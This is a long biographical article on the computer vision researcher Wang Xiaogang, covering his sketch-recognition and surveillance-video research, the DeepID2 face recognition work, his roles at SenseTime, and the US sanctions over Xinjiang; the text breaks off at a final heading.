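# Wang Xiaogang: from doctoral study at MIT to SenseTime and ACE Robotics

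## Who Wang Xiaogang is, and his studies in Hefei, Hong Kong and at MIT

Wang Xiaogang (王晓刚) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on computer vision, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that extracts information from images and video. He is a professor at The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). He co-founded SenseTime, an AI company listed in Hong Kong that became known for face recognition, and is now its chief technology officer. He also chairs ACE Robotics, a company incubated by SenseTime that makes AI models to control robots.

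Most of the dates below come from SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* page. Those for 2001 to 2004 come mainly from the *People / Alumni* page of the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) at CUHK, where Wang took his master's degree. The month of SenseTime's founding comes from CUHK.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| July 2001 | Bachelor's degree in electronic engineering and information science, University of Science and Technology of China, Hefei |
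| August 2001 to August 2003 | Master's student in MMLab, CUHK |
| September 2003 to August 2004 | Research assistant in MMLab |
| December 2003 | Master of Philosophy (MPhil) in information engineering, CUHK |
| June 2009 | Doctorate in computer science, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| August 2009 | Assistant professor of electronic engineering, CUHK |
| October 2014 | Co-founder of SenseTime |
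| October 2016 | Director of SenseTime |
| August 2020 | Professor, CUHK |
| August 2021 | Executive director of SenseTime (a board member who also works in the management) |
| By July 2026 | Chief technology officer and executive vice president of SenseTime; also chairman of ACE Robotics |

In machine learning, a program gets its rules by fitting a model to examples, so nobody has to write them by hand. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, whose simple computing units learn which features of the data to use. Wang owes most of his reputation to deep learning, but as a student, from 2001 to 2009, he worked mainly on an older and more explicitly mathematical kind of machine learning.

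### Hefei and Hong Kong

Wang comes from Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province. He entered the University of Science and Technology of China through its Special Class of Gifted Young and graduated in July 2001. A month later he was a master's student in Hong Kong.

His teacher there was Tang Xiaoou, who had earned his doctorate at MIT in 1996, joined CUHK's Department of Information Engineering in 1998, and set up MMLab in 2001, the year Wang arrived. In the South China Morning Post's *SenseTime parlays academic bona fides in facial recognition, image processing* (2021), Wang said Tang won him over during a visit to the laboratory that year by turning a photograph of him into a portrait in the style of Monet or Van Gogh. "It was eye-popping," Wang said, adding that he had been a layman in AI.

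The newspaper puts the effect down to deep neural networks, and this is very probably wrong. The papers that Tang and Wang published in 2003 and 2004 on turning photographs into drawings use no neural network at all, and their output looks like pencil work, with nothing of Monet in it. Wang himself, in the tribute that CUHK published after Tang's death, dates the laboratory's turn to deep learning to 2012, when Tang directed the group to switch. What program Tang ran that day is another matter, and the papers do not settle it. Wang may remember the picture perfectly well. The mention of neural networks stands outside his quoted words and could be the reporter's gloss. (The article also makes him a master's student in electronic engineering, whereas his department's profile, CUHK's *Prof WANG, Xiaogang 王曉剛*, gives information engineering.)

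### The face sketches

The two men wanted to help the police, who often have only an artist's drawing of a suspect, based on a witness's memory, and would like to search a file of mug shots with it. Ordinary face recognition fails because a photograph and a drawing of the same person usually differ more, pixel for pixel, than photographs of two different people. In *Face Sketch Recognition*, Tang and Wang (2004) avoided this problem by first turning every photograph in the file into a drawing, so that the computer compares drawings with drawings.

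The method needs a training set of people for whom there is both a photograph and a sketch. It starts from eigenfaces, a standard technique that finds the main ways in which a set of face images varies around the average face. With these the computer can rebuild a new photograph, approximately, as the average photograph plus a weighted sum of the training photographs:

new photo ≈ average photo + Σ cᵢ · (training photo i − average photo)

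The weights cᵢ record how much each training face contributes. The next step is to keep the weights and swap each photograph for the drawing of the same person:

new sketch ≈ average sketch + Σ cᵢ · (training sketch i − average sketch)

If the new face exactly matched one training photograph, the output would be that person's sketch. In general, it is a blend of the training sketches. The method works to the extent that drawing is a linear operation, meaning that the sketch of a blend of faces is the same blend of their sketches. It also saves a great deal of computing because it doesn't need a full table of how each photo pixel affects each sketch pixel. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, that table would have 128⁴ entries, about 268 million.

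For the first test Tang and Wang had 188 people, 88 for training and 100 for testing. The two older methods ranked the right person first about 30% of the time. The new method more than doubled that, and ranked the right person in its top ten 96% of the time. Human volunteers who could look at the sketch while they searched scored 73%, about the same as the computer, and those who had to work from memory did much worse. Tang and Wang warned against relying much on the absolute figures because the database was small.

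But artists exaggerate, so a sketch is not a linear transformation of a photograph. A big nose in the photograph is drawn even bigger. In *Face Sketch Synthesis and Recognition*, Tang and Wang (2003) therefore separated the shape of the face (the positions of its landmarks) from its texture (the light and dark), transformed each by the method above, and recombined them. They also added a statistical classifier that allowed for errors in the transformation. This time they had 606 people, 300 of them for testing. The system ranked the right photograph first in 81.3% of cases, against 6.3% for plain eigenfaces and 25.3% for a rival technique that matches graphs of facial landmarks. All the photographs were frontal and taken under controlled conditions, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would recognize faces in the street.

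A later paper by Wang and Tang, *Face Photo-Sketch Synthesis and Recognition*, cuts the face into overlapping patches and uses a Markov random field, a probability model in which neighbouring patches influence each other. This method still does not use a neural network.

### The MIT thesis

Tang recommended Wang to MIT, and Wang was due to join its vision group in September 2004, after a year as a research assistant in Hong Kong. His supervisor was Eric Grimson. His subject changed from faces to crowds and traffic, seen from too far away to recognise anyone's face. His doctoral thesis, *Learning Motion Patterns Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Wang, 2009), is about how a computer can learn what normally happens in front of a camera without anyone telling it.

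The stated use was visual surveillance. The introduction lists homeland security, crime prevention, traffic control, accident detection and the monitoring of patients, elderly people and children at home. By 2009, Wang writes, a city might have tens of thousands of cameras, far too many for people to configure one by one. The usual approach was to track each car or pedestrian and then sort the tracks, but on a busy street they often block each other from view and the tracker loses them. Other systems skipped tracking and gave each clip a single label, which is inadequate when several activities happen at once.

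Wang's way out came from the statistics of language. A topic model is a program that reads a pile of documents and notices which words tend to turn up together. "Professor" and "university" often share a document, so the model puts them in one topic, which a human reader would call education. Nobody tells the program about education. Wang carried this over to video:

1. A fixed camera films a road junction for 90 minutes. The computer compares each frame with the next and marks the pixels that have changed as moving.
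2. It gives each moving pixel a "word", made up of its rough position and its direction. The picture has 48 by 72 cells and there are four directions, which makes a vocabulary of 13,824 words.
3. It cuts the film into clips of ten seconds, 540 in all. Each clip is a "document", a bag of words whose order no longer counts.
4. It looks for words that keep occurring in the same clips. A car driving up the road sets off the cells along its path within a few seconds of each other, so those words end up in one topic. A topic here is a recurring activity.

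The formula at the heart of any such model is

p(word | clip) = Σ p(word | topic) · p(topic | clip)

with the sum running over all topics. The left side is the chance that a moving pixel picked from the clip is a given word. On the right are the share of that word in each activity and the share of each activity in the clip. Suppose a clip is 70% cars driving up the road and 30% pedestrians on a crosswalk, and that "upward motion in this cell" makes up 2% of the first activity and none of the second. The word's probability is then 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4%. The computer observes only the words. It has to work backwards to both factors on the right, looking for activities and mixtures that would make the film it has seen probable.

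The simplest models of this type, such as latent Dirichlet allocation, require the user to set the number of topics in advance, which nobody knows for a road junction. Wang therefore used a Dirichlet process, a probability rule for sorting items into groups without fixing the number of groups. If N items have been placed and n of them are in a certain group, the next item, before its content is considered, has a probability of n/(N + γ) of joining that group and γ/(N + γ) of starting a new one, where γ is a positive number that sets how readily new groups form. With 99 items placed and γ at 1, the next item has a 60% chance of joining a group of 60 and a 1% chance of starting a new one. The model then combines these probabilities with how well each group explains the item. It learns the number of topics from the data by adding a topic when the existing ones explain the data badly.

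The models are hierarchical because they stack such layers. Wang most often used Dual-HDP (HDP is short for hierarchical Dirichlet processes), which sorts words into activities and also groups clips with similar mixtures of activities. The extra layer improved the results on a toy problem with ten hidden patterns, where each document drew on either the horizontal or the vertical ones. An ordinary HDP model found 15 patterns, many of them muddled, while Dual-HDP recovered the ten almost perfectly.

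At the junction, the model found 29 activities without any labels, including cars turning right, cars stopping behind the line, and pedestrians crossing. It also sorted the clips into five groups, which Wang, Ma and Grimson call interactions in *Unsupervised Activity Perception by Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2007): vertical traffic, horizontal traffic, a right turn from one road, a left turn from another, and pedestrians crossing. These roughly match the phases of the traffic lights, although the model had no information about the lights. To check the grouping, Wang labelled all 540 clips by hand, and the model's results matched his labels for 463, or 85.74%. Finding the activities first and then grouping the clips with a standard clustering method matched only 55.6%.

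Jaywalking was not among the five. *Unsupervised Activity Perception by Hierarchical Bayesian Model*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), explains that a user has to ask for it. Wang picked two of the 29 activities, pedestrians on a certain crosswalk and cars approaching it, gave each a weight of one half, and had the computer rank the clips by how closely they matched that mixture. All 18 cases of jaywalking in the film were among the first 37 clips, and the first 12 clips all showed jaywalking.

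The model can find unusual events without a query. It gives every clip a probability, and the least probable clips are the candidates. The five least probable at the junction included a car making a turn that hardly anyone makes there, bicycles crossing the road in an odd way, and pedestrians crossing outside the crosswalk. These results are sensible, but there are only five, and Wang gives no rate of false alarms or missed events for this scene. "Abnormal" here means rare in these 90 minutes, not necessarily dangerous or illegal. The test also covers only one junction, and the model was trained on the same footage it sorted. The CSAIL page adds a train station, where the model found 22 activities in an hour of film, mostly people going up, down and past the escalators.

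For quieter places, where tracking works, Wang treated each track as a document and each point along it as a word. One chapter extends this to four cameras at a time, without telling the computer how their views overlap. The activities it learned helped to match tracks from two cameras that belonged to the same person or car. On 200 hand-labelled tracks from a street, this matching was right 93.2% of the time, against 79.8% for a method that compared appearances. The program handled crowding poorly, and in a simulation with about 57 objects in view at once, it grouped everything into a single activity.

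The second application was to brain scans. Diffusion tensor MRI measures how water moves in living tissue, and software can use this to trace the paths of nerve fibres, typically 10,000 to 100,000 per brain. Anatomists want these fibres grouped into bundles. A fibre is a curved path through space, much like a car's track, so Wang used the same model, treating each fibre as a document and the points along it as words. The model grouped 12,420 fibres into 27 clusters, which he then merged by hand into ten known structures. An earlier method had left experts with 200 clusters to merge, and the two results gave the same anatomical label to 83.2% of the fibres.

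The thesis openly describes the method's limits. The method uses only position and direction, so it would not flag a pedestrian walking down the middle of a traffic lane in the same direction as the cars, or a car going far too fast. It cannot recognize a sequence such as two people meeting, walking together and separating. If every activity in a scene goes on all the time, the model cannot separate the activities because nothing distinguishes one clip from another. It was also slow, taking about 12 hours to process an hour and a half of video. That chapter covers only technical limits and does not discuss what it might mean for the people filmed to have a machine learn their habits and flag the exceptions.

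Wang's work on crowded scenes had already appeared in 2007, and *Unsupervised Activity Perception in Crowded and Complicated Scenes Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Wang, Ma and Grimson, 2008) followed in a leading journal. CUHK later described the 2007 model as the first of its type to learn crowd behaviour without tracking or supervision. The praise comes from his own department, but it shows which part of his doctoral work he was known for when he returned to Hong Kong to teach in August 2009.

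The people Wang thanks in his thesis include Lin Dahua, a member of the same MIT group, who helped him prepare his thesis presentation. Like Wang, Lin had a bachelor's degree from the University of Science and Technology of China and a master's from Tang's laboratory. Five years after the thesis, Lin, Wang and Tang were among the founders of SenseTime.

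## Professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong

Wang joined CUHK's Department of Electronic Engineering as an assistant professor in August 2009. He became an associate professor in 2015, according to the CV he had online in January 2016, and a full professor in August 2020. *Welcome to Xiaogang Wang's Home Page!* dates the associate professorship to August 2009, but that must be a mistake, because CUHK (2014) still called him an assistant professor in an August press release.

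MMLab belonged to Tang's department, information engineering, but its site lists Wang as a professor of electronic engineering. He could belong to one department and work in the other's laboratory because a department employs a professor and assigns his teaching, while a laboratory like MMLab is a research group. Students also worked across the two departments. MMLab's news for 2014 congratulates Yi Shuai, a doctoral student of Wang's, on a Microsoft fellowship, and Bolei Zhou, whose supervisor was Tang, wrote his papers on crowds with both Tang and Wang. Wang also belonged to a laboratory in his own department, the CUHK Image and Video Processing Laboratory, which listed him on its *Academic Staff* page in 2012.

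### Crowds and pedestrians

At first, Wang continued his thesis research on the automatic analysis of surveillance video. One of his earliest grants, in December 2009, was HK$1 million from the university for "A Large Scale Video Surveillance System". Others funded work on crowded scenes, traffic control and camera networks.

In 2012 Zhou, Wang and Tang used an agent-based model that treats a crowd as many separate pedestrians, each moving by rules the computer learns from the video. Wang's MIT model of busy scenes had not picked out individuals. CUHK calls the 2012 model the first agent-based model to learn the collective dynamics of crowds. A year later the group published a measure of "collectiveness", the degree to which people in a video move as one. The intended uses were surveillance, crowd management and searching for crowd videos.

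A computer has to find individuals before it can follow them, which is difficult in a crowd because people hide one another. A detector that expects a whole body easily misses someone who shows only a head and one shoulder. Wang's group designed a deep model for detecting partly hidden people. The group also tried looking for two pedestrians at once, since an overlapping pair has a typical shape, and used the pair as evidence for each person in it. According to CUHK, by about 2013 these methods had the highest accuracy on three public tests of pedestrian detection (Caltech, ETH and TUD-Brussels).

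The third problem was that a general pedestrian detector, trained on labelled pictures from many places, does worse when a particular camera has an odd angle or an unusual background. Labelling pictures from that camera and retraining the detector would fix this, but nobody will do that for thousands of cameras. Wang's group adapted the general detector to each new scene without new labels. CUHK credits this with improving accuracy by "more than 40%" on several tests, but doesn't say whether it means percentage points or a relative gain. A detection rate of 50% would rise to 70% with a relative gain of 40%, but to 90% with a gain of 40 points.

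### The switch to deep learning

Wang says Tang gave the instruction to switch in 2012, which roughly fits the publication list. Wang had two deep learning papers that year at CVPR, the leading American vision conference, one on hidden pedestrians and one on dividing a face into its parts, so some of the work had probably begun before the instruction. CUHK counts 14 deep learning papers by MMLab at CVPR and ICCV, another top conference, from 2011 to 2013, and says this was nearly half the world total. The share is impressive, but the total was only about 30 papers, and the count is the university's own, from a tribute to Tang.

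The tribute quotes another former student, Xue Tianfan, as saying that industrialists in other countries did not recognise the importance of deep learning until 2015. This can't be right, because by 2014 Facebook had already built the face recognition system that Wang's group was trying to beat.

That system was DeepFace. Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DeepFace*, describe a nine-layer neural network that analyses each face after a 3D model of the head has been used to turn it towards the viewer. According to CUHK, Facebook had samples from 7.5 million people and the Hong Kong team had only 200,000. The original papers give similar numbers, but for photographs rather than people. Facebook used 4.4 million pictures of 4,030 people, then about 3 million more, 30 each of another 100,000 people, to refine the comparison of two faces. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face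 Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes*, had 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities. Facebook therefore had over 36 times as many pictures, which put the Hong Kong team at a real disadvantage. But Facebook's main network learned from fewer people than the CUHK collection contained, and the number of people matters a great deal in training for face recognition. When Sun and colleagues raised it from 136 to 4,349, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points.

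Computing power was also scarce. Wang recalls that graphics processors, now the standard hardware for neural networks, were not yet common, so Tang rented hundreds of ordinary processors and the team worked on them for several months. Wang's CV partly supports this, since a university grant of HK$504,000 for a cluster of graphics processors began only in July 2014, a month after the group posted its best-known result.

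### How DeepID2 works

DeepID is a family of face recognition networks that Yi Sun built at CUHK with Wang, Tang and others. The second, DeepID2, made the group famous. Sun, Chen and colleagues presented it in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, with Wang and Tang listed last.

Two photographs of one person can differ more than photographs of two different people, because of light, angle, age or expression. In August 2014, Wang told reporters that the variety among pictures of one person was the hardest part of automatic recognition (China Daily, *World's most accurate facial recognition system developed in HK*, 2014). DeepID2 turns each face into a list of 160 numbers, f, and is trained to make these lists similar for the same person and different for different people. Training uses two signals, each expressed as a loss, which is a number to be minimized.

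The identification loss comes from a guessing game. The network sees a face and has to say which of 8,192 people it is, by giving each of them a probability. If p is the probability it gives to the right person, then

Ident = −log p

A network that gives the right person a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives 10% has a loss of 2.3. The network can do well among thousands of candidates only if the 160 numbers carry a lot of information about what distinguishes people.

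But the game has a loophole. The final layer of the network, which converts the 160 numbers into a guess, can learn that two quite different lists both mean the same person. This does no harm in training. It does harm later, when the system meets strangers, because the final layer only knows the 8,192 people and is of no use for anyone else. Sun and colleagues therefore added a verification loss, which takes two faces i and j and looks at the distance d between their lists:

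Verif = ½ d² if they are the same person

Verif = ½ max(0, m − d)² if they are different people

The first line pulls two pictures of one person together. The second pushes two people apart, but only until the distance reaches a margin m, after which the loss is zero. With m at 3, two strangers at a distance of 2 cost ½, and two strangers at a distance of 4 cost nothing. For each pair, training minimises the sum

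Ident(i) + Ident(j) + λ · Verif(i, j)

where λ sets the weight of the second signal. At λ = 0 pictures of one person stay too scattered. If λ is enormous, everyone's lists collapse towards each other and the system can no longer tell people apart. A small weight, 0.05, worked well.

The second training signal raised a single network's accuracy from 92.73% to 95.12%. Sun and colleagues also tested its two halves separately. Pulling images of the same person together gave 94.87%, nearly all of the gain. Pushing images of different people apart gave only 92.98%, because training the network to identify people already separated them.

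For the complete system, the team cut each face into 400 overlapping patches, trained 200 networks on them, and kept the 25 patches that worked best together. This gives 4,000 numbers per face, which a standard method compresses to 180. A statistical model called Joint Bayesian then takes the numbers from two faces and compares how probable they are if the faces belong to the same person and if they belong to different people. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Wang and Tang, preprint, June 2014) reports 95.43% accuracy from one patch and 98.97% from 25. The team then repeated the selection six times with the remaining patches and reached 99.15% by combining all seven results.

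### Who beat people, and at what

These percentages come from a test called Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which uses 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, collected from the internet. The task is to determine whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows the same person. None of the celebrities in CUHK's training collection appear in LFW, so the network could not have memorized the test faces during training. Its 99.15% accuracy means it made about 51 mistakes, compared with about 159 for DeepFace at 97.35%.

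There are two human scores for LFW, and much of the publicity depended on which one the writer chose. People who saw only the cropped face scored 97.53%, and those who saw the whole photograph scored 99.20%. CUHK's press release compared DeepID2 with the lower figure. The DeepID2 paper more carefully calls the result "on par" with the higher one, which is fair because the gap is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. It also points out that DeepID2 was given only the face.

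GaussianFace had beaten the lower human score before DeepID2 did. Lu and Tang (2014) claimed 98.52% for it in April, in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*. Wang was not an author. Instead of a deep network, GaussianFace uses Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that adjusts its complexity to the data, so it is closer in spirit to Wang's thesis than to DeepID. CUHK credits Tang's team with the first algorithm to outdo people, in 2014, and that claim fits GaussianFace best. In his CV, Wang claims another first for DeepID2+, the next version. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, reached 99.47% with it in December, passing the higher human score too. They also found that some of its units responded to particular people or to attributes related to identity, although nobody had trained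 it on attributes.

By then, other groups were also reporting accuracy above 99%. Megvii, a Beijing company, announced 99.50% in January 2015. *DeepID3* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2015), published in February, reported 99.53%. Google's FaceNet scored 99.63% after training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, according to *VIPLFaceNet* (2016). In December, *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) listed 11 methods above 99%, the best at 99.77%. It put the highest achievable score at 99.9%, because five of the 6,000 test pairs were mislabeled.

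| System | Date | Accuracy on LFW | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 2014 | 97.35% | 159 |
| DeepID | 2014 | 97.45% | 153 |
| People, face only | | 97.53% | 148 |
| GaussianFace | April 2014 | 98.52% | 89 |
| DeepID2 | June 2014 | 99.15% | 51 |
| People, whole photograph | | 99.20% | 48 |
| DeepID2+ | December 2014 | 99.47% | 32 |
| Megvii | January 2015 | 99.50% | 30 |
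| DeepID3 | February 2015 | 99.53% | 28 |
| FaceNet | 2015 | 99.63% | 22 |

The leaders differed by six or eight pairs, so the test could no longer rank them. Some of the pairs that systems still got wrong were close to unfair. One of Megvii's failures involved Nicole Kidman made up as Virginia Woolf, which is hard to get right without having seen the film.

The best evidence on how well LFW scores predict performance outside the laboratory comes from Megvii itself. In *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) tested their system, which had scored 99.50% on LFW, on a realistic identity check of Chinese people. When set to accept only one pair of strangers in 100,000, as a security customer would want, it recognised only 66% of the true matches. People could solve 90% of the cases it failed. Age was a large part of the problem, since an identity photograph may be many years old.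 Web pictures mostly show celebrities, and LFW is about 75% male, with most of its pictures taken by professional photographers.

This was Megvii's system, not DeepID2, but there is no reason to think that DeepID2 would have avoided the problem. LFW gives the same weight to both kinds of mistake, and it tests only two pictures at a time. Searching a file is harder. If a program wrongly matches 0.85% of strangers, each search of a file of 100,000 people will produce about 850 false matches. Even on LFW photographs, DeepID3 picked the right person out of a gallery only 96.0% of the time. CUHK's *Taking Face Recognition to New Levels* (2014) claimed that the university's system achieved 99.15% "regardless of changes in lighting, make-up and camera angles", which was true of one set of news photographs but too broad as a general description.

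Zhou and colleagues trained on 5 million pictures and got little benefit from Joint Bayesian or from combining identification with verification, which was DeepID2's central idea. Perhaps verification mattered most to a team that was short of data. FaceNet suggests that a shortage of data isn't the full explanation, because Google trained it directly on the distances between faces and had far more pictures than anyone else.

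Wang's group also competed in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising everyday objects. In 2014 it came second to Google among 38 groups at finding 200 kinds of objects in photographs. In 2015 a team led by Wanli Ouyang and Wang won the contest for detecting objects in video using only the data provided. The team scored 67.8% on the standard measure, against 35.9% for the runner-up, and was best in 28 of the 30 categories.

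### Awards, citations and teaching

Wang's first awards were for his work on crowds and behaviour. In 2011 he received an award for outstanding young researchers in automatic human behaviour analysis, and in 2012 the Early Career Award of Hong Kong's Research Grants Council, which went to 19 of 300 applicants. In 2016 he received an honourable mention for the PAMI Young Researcher Award, which is open to computer vision researchers within seven years of their doctorate. The committee had never given one before and agreed unanimously to make an exception for him, according to CUHK's *Prof. WANG, Xiao Gang has been awarded an honorable mention*. His next award, in 2022, was the first Hong Kong Engineering Science and Technology Award, for deep learning in face recognition, object detection and person re-identification (finding the same person on another camera), according to CUHK's *Prof. WANG,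 Xiaogang won the inaugural Hong Kong Engineering Science and Technology* notice.

Citations of his work show how much deep learning changed his standing. The h-index in the table is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

| Source | Date | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK department profile | about 2013 | over 2,000 | 21 |
| Wang's CV | January 2016 | over 6,700 | 45 |
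| SenseTime website | online in July 2026 | over 65,000 | 120 |

The department's profile still describes him as an assistant professor under the heading "Professor". SenseTime's figure is undated and could be several years old, so it is best read as a minimum. CUHK (2023) reported that Research.com had ranked him 39th in the world and third in China in computer science. Such rankings depend heavily on citation counts and favour large, busy fields such as computer vision.

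Wang taught courses from basic circuit theory to biomedical imaging, and by early 2016 he was also teaching a new course on deep learning. It is not clear whether he still teaches or supervises students. In April 2026, CUHK's *Academic Staff* page listed him as a professor with an office in the engineering building, but it gave current courses only for lecturers.

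## Co-founder, head of research and chief scientist of SenseTime

SenseTime's founders registered its parent company in the Cayman Islands on 15 October 2014, according to the *History and Corporate Structure* chapter of its 2021 prospectus. This was four months after the DeepID2 result. Subsidiaries in Hong Kong and Beijing followed within a month. The Chinese name, Shangtang, combines the name of an ancient dynasty with Tang's surname.

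Wang describes the company as Tang's project. He told CUHK that Tang dreamed of putting AI research to industrial use, and that after the breakthrough in face recognition Tang felt the moment had come. Wang recalls that the company at one point had only enough cash to operate for a week, and that Tang had to put in his own money. Wang gives no date, but it could have been before May 2015, when the first outside investors agreed to put in US$11 million, or in 2016, since the next funding round did not begin until that October. By the middle of 2021 SenseTime had raised about US$5.2 billion in 12 rounds.

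### Who founded it

Sources differ on who founded SenseTime. CUHK names Tang, Wang and Lin Dahua, while other accounts name Tang and Xu Li, the chief executive. The *Directors and Senior Management* chapter of SenseTime's prospectus calls only Tang a "founder" and lists four other people as co-founders. In July 2026, SenseTime's website listed a slightly different group of four co-founders.

| Person | 2021 prospectus | Joined, according to the prospectus | CUHK, 2024 | SenseTime's website, July 2026 |
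|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Xiaoou | Founder | October 2014 | Founder | (died in 2023) |
| Xu Bing | Co-founder | October 2014 | | (not on the board) |
| Yang Fan | Co-founder | December 2014 | | Co-founder |
| Xu Li | Co-founder | March 2015 | | Co-founder |
| Wang Xiaogang | Co-founder | October 2016 | Founder | Co-founder |
| Lin Dahua | (not in the chapter) | | Founder | Co-founder |

The lists' different purposes explain most of the disagreement between them. The prospectus chapter covers directors and senior managers, and Lin was neither in 2021. The website covers the current board. CUHK's tribute to Tang named three of the university's own professors. Together the lists give one founder, Tang, and five co-founders, including Wang.

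Although Wang co-founded SenseTime, the company says he joined two years after it was founded. He was a full-time academic in those years, but the laboratory and the company were closely linked. SenseTime counts his CUHK team's win in the 2015 ImageNet video contest among its own milestones.

### His posts

Wang became head of research in 2016, according to One Giant Leap's *Wang Xiaogang*, a conference speaker's profile. The profile is promotional and dates DeepID to 2012, two years too early, but its 2016 date agrees with the prospectus. He joined the board of directors on 10 October 2016 and the senior management in July 2017.

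On 23 August 2021, shortly before its listing, SenseTime made Wang, Xu Li, Tang and Xu Bing executive directors. Wang had already been both a director and a manager for four years, so the new title probably changed little in his work.

Wang was chief scientist by 2021, but SenseTime gives no starting date for that title. According to the company, he supervised the research team, while Tang designed the research strategy and looked after partnerships with universities. Xu Li, as chief executive, was responsible for strategy, business development and daily operations. Lin, whom SenseTime now calls its chief scientist, has the more specialised job of planning research in newer areas such as computing infrastructure and large models, which are very large neural networks that can be adapted to many tasks.

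In the middle of 2021 SenseTime, where Wang headed research, had over 5,000 employees. About two thirds of them were scientists and engineers, and 40 professors led the research. SenseTime spent 46% of its revenue on research and development in 2018 and 71% in 2020. In the first half of 2021 it spent 1.77 billion yuan, more than its revenue of 1.65 billion.

He was also president of the Intelligent Automotive Group, which put him in charge of a business with products and customers. One Giant Leap's profile gives no starting date, but it counts research papers up to 2023, so he held the post in that year or later. Since June 2019 he has also chaired an industry alliance for augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a view of the real world.

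### SenseCore

A company that sells AI to many industries has to build many models, and each one needs data, computing power and experts' time. For some jobs there is hardly any data. A city may want a warning when a road caves in, but this seldom happens, so there are few pictures to train a model on.

SenseTime built its SenseCore platform to deal with this. The company first trains one very large "base model" on many kinds of images, then trains it a little further on the few examples available for a particular job. Because the base model has already learned a good deal about what roads look like, it needs far fewer pictures of potholes. Other software compresses the result enough to run on a phone or a camera, and automates much of the design work that researchers used to do by hand. Work on the training software at the centre of SenseCore began in 2015, before Wang formally joined.

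In *Business*, the main chapter of its prospectus, SenseTime measures its success by the number of models it produces. Its researchers produced 1,152 commercial models in 2019 and 9,673 in 2020. Output per researcher rose from 0.44 models in 2019 to 3.45 in 2020, and to an annual rate of 5.24 in the first half of 2021.

These numbers need some caution, because a model can be a large piece of work or a small variation on the last one. SenseCore evidently made models much cheaper to produce, but while the output of models rose more than eightfold in 2020, revenue rose only 14% and the number of customers went from 1,165 to 1,225.

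In 2020 SenseTime began to build a data centre in Lingang, Shanghai, with a planned capacity of 3.74 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). This would more than quadruple the company's computing power.

### Cars and large models

SenseTime began research on self-driving cars in 2016 and started working with Honda in 2017. By 2021 its products included driver assistance, a self-driving bus and a "smart cabin" system that monitors the driver's face for signs of sleepiness. The company said it was working with over 30 car companies, which had chosen it as a supplier for more than 20 million cars over the next several years.

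A single customer provided 92% of the revenue from SenseTime's car business in 2018 and still 79% in 2020. SenseTime doesn't name this customer, but one of its largest clients was a Japanese carmaker that had bought research services since 2017, a description that fits Honda. If this was the same customer, the car business brought in about 158 million yuan in 2020, less than 5% of the company's revenue. Wang told the South China Morning Post in 2021 that the investment in cars would probably need five to ten years. By 2023 the car business had grown to 384 million yuan, or 11.3% of revenue, according to SenseTime.

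In 2021 SenseTime built a computer vision model with over 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which it called the largest vision model in the world. In April 2023 it launched SenseNova, its family of large models, which is listed among the milestones in SenseTime's *About Us*.

It is hard to say how much of this is Wang's own work. One Giant Leap credits him with establishing research in computer vision, language, speech, chips, sensors, SenseCore and several other fields, which is too much for anyone to have done personally. SenseTime now assigns the planning of large models to Lin and the SenseCore business to Yang Fan. Wang supervised the organisation that did the research. That is a real achievement, but a different one from DeepID2, where he was an author of the paper that describes the method.

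### Xinjiang and the Entity List

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime and 27 other Chinese organisations on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods, software and technology to anyone on the list. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2021), the department said SenseTime was "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign against Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim minorities in the Xinjiang region.

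Fortune (2021) connects the charge to Wang's research, reporting that the department said Chinese security agencies had used DeepID in the campaign. However, the words Fortune quotes from the department do not include the name DeepID, which may be the magazine's shorthand for SenseTime's face recognition in general.

SenseTime denied the accusation. It said it was "deeply disappointed" and was working on a code of ethics for AI. It also maintained that nobody had ever used its technology for unethical purposes, though it is hard to see how a company with hundreds of customers could know this. SenseTime was more careful with investors, telling them in the *Risk Factors* chapter of its prospectus that it could not guarantee that others would not misuse its technology.

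In December 2021, the US Treasury accused a subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime, of developing face recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs. SenseTime rejected this accusation too.

The company's best evidence is its sales record. KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions* reports, citing the prospectus, that sales to customers in Xinjiang peaked in 2019 at 0.6% of revenue, which would be about 18 million yuan, and that there were none in the first half of 2021. SenseTime said the earlier sales had complied with Chinese law.

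So Xinjiang was never important to SenseTime financially. But the figures are weaker evidence of where its software was used. Between a quarter and a third of SenseTime's customers were system integrators, firms that assemble a whole project for a government or a business, and SenseTime records the integrator as its customer even when somebody else uses the product. If an integrator in another province installed the software in Xinjiang, SenseTime might not have counted the sale as a Xinjiang sale. The figures also don't disprove the Treasury's accusation, which was about what SenseTime had built.

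SenseTime had also sold two stakes. One was 49% of SenseNets, a company that helped to track the movements of more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang. Fortune and the South China Morning Post both describe the other as 51% of Leon Technology, a surveillance company. It was more likely 51% of a "smart policing" venture that SenseTime had set up with Leon in 2017, since the Financial Times reported in April 2019 that SenseTime had sold its stake in a security joint venture in Xinjiang. That sale came six months before the Entity List decision, so the decision can't have been the reason for it.

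### The effect on research

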